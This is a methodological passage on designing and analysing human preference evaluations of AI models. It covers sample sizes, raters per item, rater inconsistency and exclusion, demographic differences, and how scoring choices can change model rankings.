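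7. Set the advantage to zero, keep everything else and run the simulation again. Significant results in either direction are now false positives, and they should make up about 5% of the total.
8. Try other numbers of raters and prompts, and try variances above and below the pilot's estimates.

Card and colleagues simulated 200 studies per setting. When true power is 80%, a power estimate from 200 simulated studies has a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points, compared with 1.3 points for 1,000 studies.

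Researchers often skip step 7, and it can change the plan completely. Suppose the planned analysis for the study with 60 raters and 40 prompts is a t-test on the raters' means. If every simulated study draws new prompts, the test will find a significant difference about 58% of the time when the models are equal on average. If the simulation keeps one fixed set of prompts on which the models are equal, the rate will be 5%. The researcher should redraw the prompts if the paper's claim will cover new ones. This check also shows whether an ordinal model's extra power is real or comes from p-values that are too small.

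### How large an effect to plan for

Step 3 deliberately ignores the advantage found in the pilot. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, does use it, in a shortcut for studies that record only wins and losses. If people choose the better model with probability ½ + δ, a study needs about

n = 2.63 / δ²

judgments, not counting ties, for 90% power at the 0.05 level. Halving the margin quadruples the cost. Lee suggests estimating δ from a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments, and gives the example of a model that wins 56% of 50 pilot judgments, which implies a study of 731.

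A pilot of 50 is too small to support this calculation, though the arithmetic is right. The 95% interval for that win rate runs from about 42% to 70%. If the true rate were 70%, fewer than 70 judgments would be enough, but the interval also includes 50%, which would mean no preference. Researchers can avoid this problem by deciding what margin would matter and then checking whether their budget allows enough judgments to detect it.

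Small margins occur in practice. Lee looked at 34 pairs of models on Chatbot Arena with at least 200 decisive votes each. Six had win rates within 10 points of even, and the median pair among them would need about 500 votes. On MT-Bench, which uses a fixed set of prompts, three of 15 pairs were that close, and the median pair among them would need nearly 1,900 votes.

These numbers are based on the assumption that judgments are independent. Lee checked this by allowing votes on the same prompt to be correlated, and found that the standard errors hardly changed. But Arena visitors almost never submit the same prompt twice, so the data had little correlation of that kind. The check also didn't cover correlation among votes from visitors who vote many times.

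Lee also reports that preferences varied about 1.5 times as much between prompts on the Arena as on MT-Bench, and concludes that curated prompts make differences easier to detect. That conclusion may be true, but part of the gap is probably an artefact. The Arena estimate for variance within prompts is zero, as happens when each prompt has one vote. A single vote gives a win rate of 0 or 1, so ordinary disagreement between voters is counted as variance between prompts.

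### The case for one rating per item

The classical advice for a fixed budget is to spread it over as many items as possible. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) tested this on machine translation in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*. Professional translators marked errors in the output of 13 to 15 systems on 181 documents, with three translators per document. Riley and colleagues repeatedly drew smaller studies from these ratings and measured how often all the significant differences in one study had the same direction in another.

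Studies with one rating per document were consistently more stable than studies with two ratings on half as many documents. The crossed formula predicts this result in Riley and colleagues' setting whatever the variances are, as long as documents vary at all, although they say it depends on whether raters or documents add more noise. Each language pair had a pool of only six or seven translators, so a second rating per document brought in no new people and σᵤ²/n stayed about the same. The total number of ratings also stayed the same, so the only real change was halving the number of documents. Where a second rating does bring in new people, two ratings per document can be more stable.

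Rankings in the study were also much more stable when one translator rated every system's version of a document. For English to German, this roughly doubled the stability measure. Direct comparisons already have this advantage because the same rater judges both outputs.

The recommended sample size also depends on how success is measured. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a study of synthetic speech in Indian languages, reports how many raters a leaderboard needs before its ranking correlates at 0.95 with the ranking from all the data. It needed about 200 raters for five systems but only about 100 for seven, probably because a single ranking error lowers the correlation more when there are fewer systems. If two neighbouring systems swap places, the rank correlation falls to 0.90 with five systems, which misses the target, but only to 0.96 with seven, which meets it. With 200 raters,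 adding sentences mainly made the scores more precise and did little to improve the ranking further.

Anyone repeating an earlier study must also decide how many raters and prompts to use. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends drawing new stimuli as well as new participants, and says researchers will often need more stimuli than the original study had.

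### The case for many ratings per item

A group at Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology has reached nearly the opposite conclusion in a series of papers about the number of items and the number of ratings per item. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, simulated people's ratings of offensive or toxic posts, along with two models meant to reproduce them. When they scored models by the average distance from people's mean rating, extra ratings per item helped more than extra items. Even with 1,000 items, the difference between the models needed at least 25 ratings per item to reach significance. When they counted only which model was closer on each item, extra items helped more.

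Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, extended this to labels without a numeric scale. They simulated a model A that gives each label with the same probability as people do, and a model B that does the same except that random noise replaces part of its label probabilities. For each total budget, from 100 to 50,000 ratings, they looked for the K that best separated A from B.

They used several measures. Accuracy compares the model's most common label with the most common label from people. Total variation compares the full distributions, so a model that answers "toxic" 90% of the time gets a poor score if only 60% of people would. For 30% noise, the table gives the smallest budget at which the difference was significant and the best number of ratings per item at that budget.

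| Dataset | Accuracy: budget | Ratings per item | Total variation: budget | Ratings per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES (safety of chatbot conversations) | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Stanford toxicity (social media comments) | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| D3code (offensiveness, 21 countries) | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |

An example shows why the measures differ so much. Suppose 60% of people would call a comment toxic, model A also labels it toxic 60% of the time, and model B does so 50% of the time. With five answers per comment from people and from each model, the average gap between the observed shares is 0.24 for A and 0.26 for B. With so few answers, the shares differ by chance, so even a model that matches people perfectly has a large gap. With 100 answers, the gaps are 0.06 and 0.10. More comments would make all these averages more precise but wouldn't widen the difference between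 0.24 and 0.26.

The opposite is true for accuracy. Noise is easier to see with one answer per item than with the most common of many answers, because B's most common answer is usually still correct when the noise is moderate.

Both measures assess how well a model reproduces people's labels, not which of two models people prefer. A mean grade is simpler, because one rater's overly generous grade on one prompt offsets a harsh grade on another. The researcher doesn't need an accurate estimate for any single prompt, so the crossed formula applies, and extra ratings on the same prompts soon add little precision.

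The simulated flaw also favours using few items. Model B has the same share of noise on every item, whereas a real model may do well on most prompts and fail on a few kinds. The DICES result for total variation uses about six conversations, and the other two use seven or eight. Few developers would trust a safety comparison that small, however many people had rated each conversation. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they did not explore other kinds of noise or check their recommendations on newly collected data. Their confidence intervals were also often narrowest with far fewer ratings per item, such as seven for total variation on DICES.

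Korn and Welty (2026) say in *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary for a wider audience, that the usual three to five raters are often too few and that reliable results often need more than ten. They compare asking 1,000 people to try one meal each at a restaurant with asking 20 people to try the same 50 meals. The first plan is clearly better for estimating an overall preference, while the second is better for learning about particular meals. With the invented study's variances, the standard error of the overall preference is 0.04 for 1,000 raters on 1,000 different prompts and 0.17 for 20 raters on the same 50 prompts.

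Müller and colleagues studied film recommendations and found that the reliability of a conversation's accuracy score was 0.30 with one rater and 0.69 with about five. By the same formula, it would reach 0.81 with ten. Their power analysis also concerned agreement between raters. With 200 conversations and five raters each, they had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation between raters as low as 0.06. This result is little help in estimating the power to compare two recommenders.

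### Tracking raters from one item to the next

The simulations in *Forest vs Tree* treat every rating as if it came from a new person. Pandita, Welty and colleagues dropped that assumption in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (May 2026). They built simulated datasets by bootstrapping real ratings (resampling them with replacement) and compared three ways of doing it.

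- Crossed resampling draws a set of items and a set of raters, and uses those raters' answers on all the items. It needs data in which everyone rated everything, such as DICES, where 123 people rated the same 350 conversations.
- Per-item resampling draws the items, then draws a new set of raters for each one from the people who rated it. A rater's habits no longer carry over from item to item.
- Batch resampling suits the toxicity data, where groups of raters each judged a batch of 20 comments. It draws batches, then items within each batch, then one set of raters to use for the whole batch.

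As before, a simulated model A matched people, and a model B had some of its answers randomly changed. The table shows the smallest budget that gave a significant difference between the two models, with and without tracking raters in the resampling.

| Dataset and measure | Answers changed | Raters not tracked | Raters tracked |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES, accuracy | 30% | 5,000 (p = 0.019) | 5,000 (p = 0.045) |
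| DICES, accuracy | 20% | 25,000 | more than 50,000 |
| DICES, distance between distributions | 20% | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| Toxicity, accuracy | 30% | 500 | 2,500 |
| Toxicity, distance between distributions | 30% | 500 | 1,000 |

The first row has 125 conversations with 40 ratings each. Under crossed resampling, the same 40 raters judge every conversation, so a rater with unusual views affects all of them. Under per-item resampling, each conversation gets a different set of 40 raters, and the quirks of all 123 people average out across the study. Ignoring who gave which rating therefore overstates n in the crossed formula.

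The fivefold increase for toxicity is rough because Pandita and colleagues tried only certain budgets, including 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,500. The true requirement could have risen by a factor of anywhere from two to ten. They used only per-item resampling for D3code, so we can't tell from that dataset what tracking raters would have changed.

Tracking raters also raised the best number of ratings per item for the distance measure, from 40 to 100 on DICES and from 9 to 20 on toxicity, both with 30% of answers changed. For accuracy on toxicity, the best number stayed at one. Pandita and colleagues recommend that dataset builders seriously consider more raters per item, but under crossed resampling a higher K also means more people in the whole study. The DICES results therefore don't show how much of the benefit comes from more ratings on each conversation and how much from a larger panel. The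 toxicity figures are also limited because each comment had only about five raters, so a simulated comment with 20 ratings repeats the same few people's answers.

If every rater in the pilot judged every prompt, crossed resampling could also replace step 4 of the power simulation. The researcher would draw raters and prompts from the pilot and keep the grades those raters gave those prompts, without needing thresholds or normal distributions. But if the pilot had only four prompts, resampling can't add any variation between prompts beyond what those four contain.

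## Are differences between raters error or information?

Asking more people about each item makes sense if their disagreement is worth measuring, but some of it may be noise, and the rate at which raters agree can't show how much. Suppose 60% of answers to an item favour response A. Perhaps no rater has a settled view and each would pick A 60% of the time, or perhaps 60% of raters would always pick A and the other 40% never would. In both cases, two raters chosen at random agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Asking the same raters again would distinguish the cases, because raters without a settled view would repeat their choice 52% of the time, while raters with one would always repeat it.

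At least four things can make answers differ, and each needs different data to detect it.

| Cause | What happens | Data that reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency | The same rater answers the same item differently | Repeated items, with earlier answers hidden |
| Use of the scale | One rater says "much better" where another says "slightly better", whichever model is ahead | Several items per rater, some favouring each model |
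| Taste | A rater keeps favouring one model or one kind of response | Many items per rater, ideally with some repeats |
| Carelessness | Answers have nothing to do with the responses | Items with an obvious answer, answer times, runs of identical grades |

Severity and discrimination parameters describe the second row. Taste is the hardest to isolate, because a rater may also understand the question differently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "helpful", which one person may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Both can answer consistently, so repeated items won't reveal that they interpret the word differently. Researchers have to ask raters what they thought the question meant, or compare their answers across related questions.

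*The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) uses "variation" rather than "disagreement" as the overall term, because "disagreement" implies that two views can't both hold. It assumes that people usually give their best judgment. That is a reasonable starting point for preferences, but it has to be checked against the data.

### Asking the same person twice

Researchers rarely report how often raters agree with themselves. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) argue in *Consistency is Key* that researchers should report this alongside agreement between raters, to show how stable the labels are.

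Repeats can separate two things that the crossed model combined in its leftover term. If rater r judges item i on occasion t, we can write

grade = β + uᵣ + wᵢ + vᵣᵢ + εᵣᵢₜ,

where vᵣᵢ is the rater's lasting reaction to that particular item and εᵣᵢₜ is whatever changes from one occasion to the next. With one answer per item, only the sum of v and ε is visible. In the invented study, that sum has a variance of 0.208. If the six raters really did come back the next day and give identical grades, all of it would belong to v, and none of it would be inconsistency.

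In the memory study's three-day retest, the ten participants chose the same side in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% after an initial "much better" and 58.6% after "slightly better". If the 75 answers were independent, the 95% interval for the overall rate would run from about 57% to 77%, but it is probably wider because the answers came from only ten people. The gap between strong and weak preferences is 15 points with a standard error of about 11, so chance could easily explain it.

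A rate of 58.6% is also further from guessing than it may look, because raters could answer "about the same" on the repeat, which counts as a change. Ties made up 18% of the study's usable judgments, so a rater who guessed on the repeat, choosing ties at that rate, would pick the same side as before only about 41% of the time.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* compares the 73.9% retest rate with its own model's accuracy, 72.8% on clear preferences, and describes the model as approaching human consistency. But a model's accuracy can exceed the retest rate. Leaving ties aside, if every comparison were equally unstable, a retest rate of 73.9% would mean that raters made their usual choice 85% of the time (0.85² + 0.15² is about 0.74). A model that always predicted each rater's usual choice would then be right 85% of the time. The ceiling would be as low as 74% only if some comparisons were completely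 settled and raters chose at random on the rest.

In a second small retest, raters answered a different question more consistently. For *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, then rescored some pairs after a delay with the responses in reverse order. Out of 24 repeats each, they gave the same score 16 times for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning. The average changes were 0.33, 0.25 and 0.21 points, so every change was a single grade. We would expect this from raters whose impressions barely moved but lay close to a threshold between grades. Similarity is probably easier to judge consistently than preference, though, so the result may not carry over.

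### Large contradictions

Some contradictions are much too large for thresholds to explain. Ghafouri and colleagues searched two public datasets for cases where one person scored the same or nearly the same content more than once. In PRISM, which contains scored chatbot replies, one annotator scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people scored how harmful prompts were, three pairs of prompts had the same meaning in different words. The same person's two scores for a pair differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of 281 cases.

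Ghafouri and colleagues sorted 44 contradictions about identical content in PRISM by cause. They classed 25 as "non-attitudes", meaning that the person had no real preference, and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. They also report that all the contradictions about generic content were non-attitudes, but this follows almost directly from the definition, since they used the content to decide whether a preference was plausible. The 44 cases show that people contradict themselves, but the causes assigned to them are mostly interpretation.

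Ghafouri and colleagues found that in PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. Filtering out the highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They conclude that inconsistency is biased towards permissive judgments, so it doesn't cancel out.

Part of this pattern may come from the ends of the scale. Someone who scores nearly every harmful prompt close to 100 has much less room to differ by 15 points, the cut-off for an inconsistency, than someone who uses the middle. If so, removing inconsistent annotators changes the verdicts by removing lenient annotators from the panel. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a trained reward model. They also found that demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so researchers can't avoid it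 by recruiting a particular type of person.

### Careless raters and exclusion rules

Attention checks catch raters who aren't reading. The similarity study showed raters pairs of identical responses, and 46 of 48 judgments gave the maximum score, with none below 4. Passing one check is weak evidence that a rater is reading, because a person clicking at random on a five-point scale passes a fifth of the time. The chance of passing three checks this way is under 1%. In a preference study, the right answer to an identical pair is "about the same", so the check doesn't work on scales without a midpoint.

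Before recoding the grades, researchers should also look for raters who keep giving the same answer. A rater who always chooses "A slightly better" is easy to spot while the grades are still recorded by screen position. Once the signs are flipped so that positive grades favour the new model, that rater's answers become a mixture of +1 and −1 and look like those of someone with no strong leaning.

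Exclusion rules vary a lot. The memory study dropped incomplete pairs, failed attention checks and other "abnormal" behaviour, removing 151 of 972 judgments (16%). Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, had a language model warn participants about low-effort messages as they typed, and removed anyone with three warnings, less than 1.6% of the sample. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, flagged raters who disagreed with others unusually often, gave the same response too often or took an unusual amount of time. They then checked these raters' answers by hand and excluded 31 people.

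Excluding raters because they disagree with others is risky, especially in a study of disagreement, and inspection by hand only partly removes the risk. Repeated clicks and implausible response times are better grounds for exclusion because they don't depend on which side the rater took. A researcher can write these rules down before seeing the data and report the result with and without the excluded raters.

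Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, tried to separate minority views from careless answers statistically. Their model gives each group of annotators its own correct label for every item. It assumes that an annotator either gives the group's label or "spams", and it estimates how often each annotator spams. They tested it on simulated data with 150 annotators, a fifth of them in a minority group, who gave binary labels to 500 items. Its estimates of annotators' reliability had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, an older model that assumes a single correct label for everyone. Where the groups disagreed, the older methods increasingly got the minority's labels wrong.

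The new model was still less accurate for the minority than for the majority. With five answers per item and a fifth of annotators in the minority, about a third of items would have no minority answer. The simulations also assumed that everyone in a group holds the same view, but in real data, someone who disagrees with their own demographic group could still look like a spammer.

### How many raters lean the other way

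Once careless raters are out of the data, a mixed model can describe how much tastes differ. Suppose that the new model has a mean advantage of 0.3 on the latent scale, and that the advantage varies between raters with a standard deviation of 0.6. The 0.6 is the spread of the random slope in ratings of single responses, or of the rater's random intercept in comparisons coded towards the new model. The share of raters whose own leaning favours the old model is

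Φ(−0.3 / 0.6) = Φ(−0.5) = 0.31.

So although the average favours the new model, about 31% of raters lean the other way. A paper that reports only the average advantage of 0.3 and a small p-value would leave this out.

The win rate wouldn't show it either. If single answers vary around each rater's leaning with a standard deviation of 1, and we ignore ties and differences between prompts, 40% of answers favour the old model. If all raters had the same leaning of 0.3, the figure would be 38%. We can't distinguish these situations with only one answer from each person.

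Counting the raters who favour the old model is also misleading when each gives only a few answers. If every rater had the same leaning of 0.3 towards the new model, noise would still make 27% of them appear to favour the old model over four answers, and 9% over 20 answers. Unlike a simple count, the mixed model accounts for this noise when it estimates how much raters' leanings vary.

The 31% depends on the assumption that leanings follow a normal curve. A population in which 80% of raters have a leaning of 0.6 and 20% have one of −0.9 has the same mean and standard deviation. Only 20% of raters prefer the old model in that population, but they prefer it strongly. With enough answers per rater, a plot of the raters' estimated leanings may show these two groups.

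### Demographics and safety ratings

Homan and colleagues asked whether age, race, gender and education explain differences of this kind. In their data, 252 raters in the United States and India judged 1,340 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply, with 60 to 104 raters per conversation. A rater's overall judgment of a conversation was unsafe if they answered "unsafe" to any of the detailed safety questions, unsure if their worst answer was "unsure", and safe otherwise.

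In one conversation, the user suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully went along with it. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. The example was picked for illustration, but treating the minority's answers as errors here would discard information.

The researchers fitted Bayesian ordinal models with random intercepts for raters and conversations, then added demographics and the round of data collection. The table gives the share of variance on the latent scale that each model explained.

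| Model | With random effects | Fixed effects only |
|---|---|---|
| Rater and conversation alone | 0.588 | 0 |
| Adding demographics and round | 0.604 | 0.281 |
| Adding combinations with race | 0.604 | 0.297 |

Adding demographics raises the total only from 0.588 to 0.604, because the simplest model already has an intercept for every rater, estimated from about 400 answers each. If older raters are less likely to call a conversation unsafe, their intercepts are lower whether or not the model includes age. Adding age attributes some of that variance to age instead of to unexplained personal differences, without changing the total much. Demographics are therefore of little use for predicting another answer from a rater already in the data. They could still help predict a new rater's answers, which is usually the more interesting question.

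The right-hand column doesn't show how much demographics would help, because it also includes the effect of the collection round, and the third round contained a higher proportion of unsafe conversations. The models also seem to be fitted to different sets of raters. The overall predictive score is a sum over ratings, and it is 16% smaller in magnitude once demographics are included, which is about what would happen if the software dropped the 44 raters who hadn't reported their race. A better test would fit the models without some of the raters, then check whether demographics improve predictions of those raters' answers.

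Homan and colleagues conclude that race has an effect mainly in combination with other characteristics. For example, South Asian women were more likely than White raters to report a safety problem, and East Asian women were less likely. Age, however, had a clear effect of its own, with younger raters reporting more problems.

The conclusion about race depends partly on which coefficients one reads. In the model with combinations, a racial group's coefficient describes only the reference case, here men with a college degree in the first round. In the model without combinations, South Asian and Indigenous raters were clearly more likely than White raters to report problems, and East Asian raters were clearly less likely. No model includes country, so part of the South Asian difference could be a difference between India and the United States.

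Some combinations also rest on very few people, since only ten raters were Indigenous. Homan and colleagues highlight a link between lower education and more "unsafe" ratings in this group, with an estimated ratio of 3.12 relative to White raters, but the 95% interval runs from 0.79 to 15.71. This is a reason to recruit more Indigenous raters, but it is not enough evidence to describe how Indigenous people with less education judge chatbots.

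### HUMAINE: groups in a model with ties

Petrova and colleagues describe HUMAINE, a project that recruited far more people and asked each of them for much less. Prolific, a company that supplies research participants, ran it with 23,404 people in the US and UK. Participants talked to two anonymous models at once, then chose a winner or a tie overall and on four specific qualities. The project collected 119,890 judgments across these five measures, so each person made roughly one comparison. The data can therefore show differences between groups, but can't separate one person's taste from inconsistency.

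Their model starts from the gap between models A and B for a particular rater,

η = (θ_A − θ_B) + (u_A − u_B) / √3,

where θ is a model's general skill and u is the sum of its adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. The chances of the three outcomes are

P(A wins) = e^η / Z, P(tie) = ν / Z, P(B wins) = e^(−η) / Z,

with Z = e^η + e^(−η) + ν. The parameter ν sets how common ties are on each measure. For two level models, a tie rate of 10% corresponds to a ν of about 0.22, and a rate of 65% to about 3.7. These are the actual tie rates for the overall winner and for "trust, ethics and safety". With η at 0.3, A would win 58% to 32% on the former and 23% to 13% on the latter. Win rates that include ties would make A's lead look much smaller on safety, although the lead is the same in the model.

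A tie on safety may not mean that the two models were equally safe. *HUMAINE*, Prolific's post about the project, suggests that the question may not have applied to many conversations. People chose their own topics, and a chat about cooking gives little evidence about ethics.

The group adjustments use partial pooling, which pulls each group's estimate towards the average, more strongly when the groups look alike or the data are sparse. A parameter τ controls how widely the adjustments can vary on each of the three demographic dimensions. Its prior has a mean of only 1/12, and at that value a typical adjustment would shift an even preference to about 53% to 47%. With roughly 2,000 comparisons per group, the data can outweigh this prior, but it does favour very small differences between groups.

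Models' rankings varied most with raters' age. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models.

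Ranks exaggerate small differences, because many lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable and could swap places by chance. Prolific's earlier analysis, which used slightly less data, found more disagreement between ethnic groups than between political groups, while the later analysis found the opposite. Both analyses supported the finding about age.

Because the HUMAINE model adds its adjustments together, it cannot represent a preference specific to a combination of groups, such as young Black raters. It would divide such a preference between the age and ethnicity adjustments. Homan and colleagues thought these combinations were the most important.

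### Pooling raters or reporting groups

A developer who will release one model to everyone needs an overall answer, and pooling gives the most precise one. But the average depends on who took part. Suppose that the new model's advantage is 0.4 among younger people and −0.2 among older people. The average is 0.1 in a sample that is half young, but −0.02 in a population that is 30% young, so the sample favors the new model while the population slightly favors the old one. Petrova and colleagues address this by weighting the group adjustments to match census figures, so that their estimand is explicitly the average preference of adults in the two countries.

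The case for reporting distributions is that the average may describe very few people. Jiang and colleagues studied pairs of responses to open-ended queries, and for some pairs the 25 answers were spread almost evenly over the whole scale. A mean near "about the same" would suggest that people were indifferent when they held opposite preferences. However, one answer per person can't show who would express the same preference if asked again.

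Jiang and colleagues also found that automatic judges matched average human preferences less well on the pairs that divided people most. Some of that drop results from averaging. When votes split evenly, the average preference is close to zero, so divisive pairs leave little variation for any judge to predict.

Reporting groups separately soon leaves few votes for each comparison. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) reanalysed HUMAINE votes on 15 models, where the largest ethnic group cast 14,266 votes and the smallest 1,392. Fifteen models make 105 pairs, so the smallest group averages about 13 votes per pair. A win rate from 13 votes has a margin of error of about 27 percentage points, compared with 8 points for the largest group.

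Partial pooling reduces that noise, but it can also hide a real minority preference. Suppose that the average advantage is 0.3, that raters within a group vary with a standard deviation of 0.6, and that groups vary with a standard deviation of 0.2. One group really prefers the old model, with an advantage of −0.3. A partial-pooling model multiplies the group's observed difference from the average by

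0.2² / (0.2² + 0.6²/n),

where n is the number of raters in the group, whose leanings we assume the data reveal exactly.

| Raters in the group | Multiplier | Typical pooled estimate | Margin of error without pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.53 | −0.02 | ±0.37 |
| 100 | 0.92 | −0.25 | ±0.12 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | −0.29 | ±0.04 |

With ten raters per group, pooling makes a group that dislikes the new model appear neutral. Without pooling, groups with the same preference can appear to differ. If 22 groups of ten raters all had the same true advantage of 0.3, the lowest group average would typically be about −0.06, and someone would probably mistake that chance result for a real difference.

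Pooled estimates are the better guide for decisions about the average user, but they can be dangerous for safety decisions. The model pulls the estimate for the group with the fewest raters most strongly towards the average, and that group may also be the most exposed to the harm. Researchers can address this by recruiting more people from small groups than their share of the population, as HUMAINE did, and then using weights to restore the population's proportions. Where that isn't possible, they can publish each group's number of raters and the share of its answers in each grade next to the pooled estimate, so that readers can see how far the model moved it.

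## How analysis choices change what feedback data seem to say

Before researchers fit a statistical model, they decide which preference judgments to keep and how to score them. Those decisions can change which AI model ranks highest.

### One dataset, two winners

Suppose that 400 raters each compare the new model with the old one on a different prompt. Sixty percent answer +1 (new model slightly better) and 40% answer −2 (old model much better). The new model wins most of the comparisons, but its mean grade is

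0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−2) = −0.2,

which puts the old model ahead.

A sign test favours the new model with a p-value far below 0.001, while a t-test on the grades favours the old one with a p-value of 0.007, so chance is not a good explanation for the conflict. Both calculations are correct, but the sign test uses only the direction of each preference, while the t-test also uses its strength.

| Figure | Result | Question it answers |
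|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 60% for the new model | Which model would a randomly chosen rater pick? |
| Median grade | +1 | What does the middle rater think? |
| Mean grade | −0.2 | Which model is ahead if one "much better" cancels two "slightly better"s? |
| Win rate among strong preferences | 0% for the new model | Which model do people pick when they see a big difference? |
| Share of −2 answers | 40% | How often is the new model much worse? |

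The sign of the mean depends on how much a "much better" rating counts relative to a "slightly better" one. If it counts 1.5 times as much, the models tie, and at any lower ratio the new model leads. The win rate might be a reasonable guide for someone choosing a model for casual chat, but someone choosing one to answer medical questions should probably worry more about the last row.

An ordinal model doesn't settle which model raters prefer, because the result depends on whether the software keeps unused grades. If we fit one with symmetric thresholds to all five grades, the new model's advantage is about −0.37, and the fit predicts that the new model wins only 35% of comparisons. The fit also predicts that a third of raters will say "old model slightly better", a grade nobody chose. If the software first drops the three unused grades, only one threshold is left, at zero, and the advantage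 becomes +0.25. The software's default can reverse the result because a single bell curve can't describe these answers.

The mix of prompts also affects the mean. Suppose all the −2 answers came from coding prompts, which made up 40% of the study but make up only 20% of real use. Reweighting the answers to match real use changes the mean from −0.2 to 0.8 − 0.4 = +0.4. The mean grades for the study's prompts and for users' prompts are different estimands, and here they have opposite signs.

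### Ties, weak preferences and excluded raters

Dropping ties can't change which of two models is ahead in a single comparison, because a tie favors neither, but it can change the ranking of several models. Suppose model A gets 30 wins, 20 losses and 50 ties against a common rival, while model B gets 54 wins, 41 losses and 5 ties. Without the ties, A leads with 60% wins to B's 57%. Counting each tie as half a win puts B ahead, 56.5% to 55%. The first method measures how often a model wins when raters see a difference, and the second measures how far ahead of the rival it is overall.

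Developers who train models on preferences usually drop ties. When Khorasani and colleagues did this, they kept 6,766 of 8,677 training comparisons from HelpSteer2, a loss of 22%, and 36,299 of 38,459 from HelpSteer3, a loss of 6%. HelpSteer3 raters could not choose a tie, so the ties in that dataset were splits between raters, and dropping them removes cases where people disagreed.

Dropping weak preferences is riskier because it can reverse the result. In the example, every weak answer favours the new model, so dropping them takes its win rate from 60% to zero. The usual argument for dropping weak preferences is that they are noisy, and raters in the memory study did repeat them less often than strong ones. But if they were only noise, they would split about evenly between the models, and keeping them would pull the win rate towards 50% without reversing it. A researcher who wants to drop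 weak preferences should first check whether they favour the same model as the strong ones. If they don't, the paper should report the disagreement as a finding.

Rules for excluding raters can also change which model comes out ahead. Suppose that 60 of 100 raters give the new model +1 and the other 40 give it −2, so the mean grade is −0.2. Removing ten of the 40 raises the mean to zero, and removing one more puts the new model ahead. A rule that excludes people for disagreeing with the majority could easily do this, because the majority gave +1.

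### Choices, rankings and ratings from the same people

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, collected several kinds of judgment from the same people, which makes it possible to compare them directly. They invited back 530 participants from 52 countries who had scored chatbot replies two years earlier for the PRISM dataset. Each participant talked to four anonymous chatbots on four topics:

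- a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, with no further training;
- a "pooled" version, fine-tuned on everyone's PRISM preferences;
- a "personalised" version, which also learned from the participant's own preferences;
- a "prompted" version, which received a description of the participant as text.

Participants first saw one response from each of four chatbots and chose their favourite. After longer conversations, they ranked the chatbots, rated each from 0 to 100, and stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription, up to $10.

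The chatbots rank in the same order on all these measures. Participants chose the personalised version first in 31.8% of trials, the pooled version in 28.5%, the base model in 22.0% and the prompted version in 17.7%. On the 0–100 scale, the personalised version scored 5.8 points above the base model, the pooled version 4.3 points above and the prompted version 3.6 points below.

The measures differ only on the narrow gap between the top two. The p-values in the last column below are adjusted because the researchers compared several pairs.

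| Measure | Lead of personalised over pooled | p-value | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | 0.113 (log-odds) | 0.045 | 0.054 |
| Ranked first after conversation | 0.058 (log-odds) | 0.309 | 0.309 |
| Full ranking | 0.072 (log-odds) | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| Rating from 0 to 100 | 1.46 points | 0.031 | 0.035 |
| Willingness to pay | $0.10 a week | 0.043 | 0.052 |

After the adjustment, the lead is significant for the preference rating but not for the choices, rankings or prices. Two other 0–100 ratings, for how engaging and how personalised the chatbots seemed, also gave significant leads. Kirk and colleagues attribute the difference to the ratings' finer scale. That may be part of the reason, since using the whole ranking gave a smaller p-value than using only the top place. But adjusted p-values of 0.035 and 0.054 are very similar evidence, and they look like opposite results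 only because they fall on either side of the usual 0.05 cut-off.

The analysis of the ratings was also more lenient than the analysis of first choices. It included a random intercept for each participant but no random slope for how much that person prefers one chatbot to another. The analysis of first choices used standard errors clustered by participant, which allow for such personal preferences. The unadjusted p-value for the ratings would rise above 0.05 if participants' preferences between the top two chatbots had a standard deviation of about 8 points, which would not be surprising on a 100-point scale.

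Agreement was weaker for individual participants than for the averages. When Kirk and colleagues turned each person's ratings into a ranking and compared it with the ranking that person had just given, the top chatbot matched in only 68.8% of trials. Such inconsistencies can largely cancel out in a ranking of four chatbots across 530 people, but they matter much more to a developer who wants to predict what one person likes.

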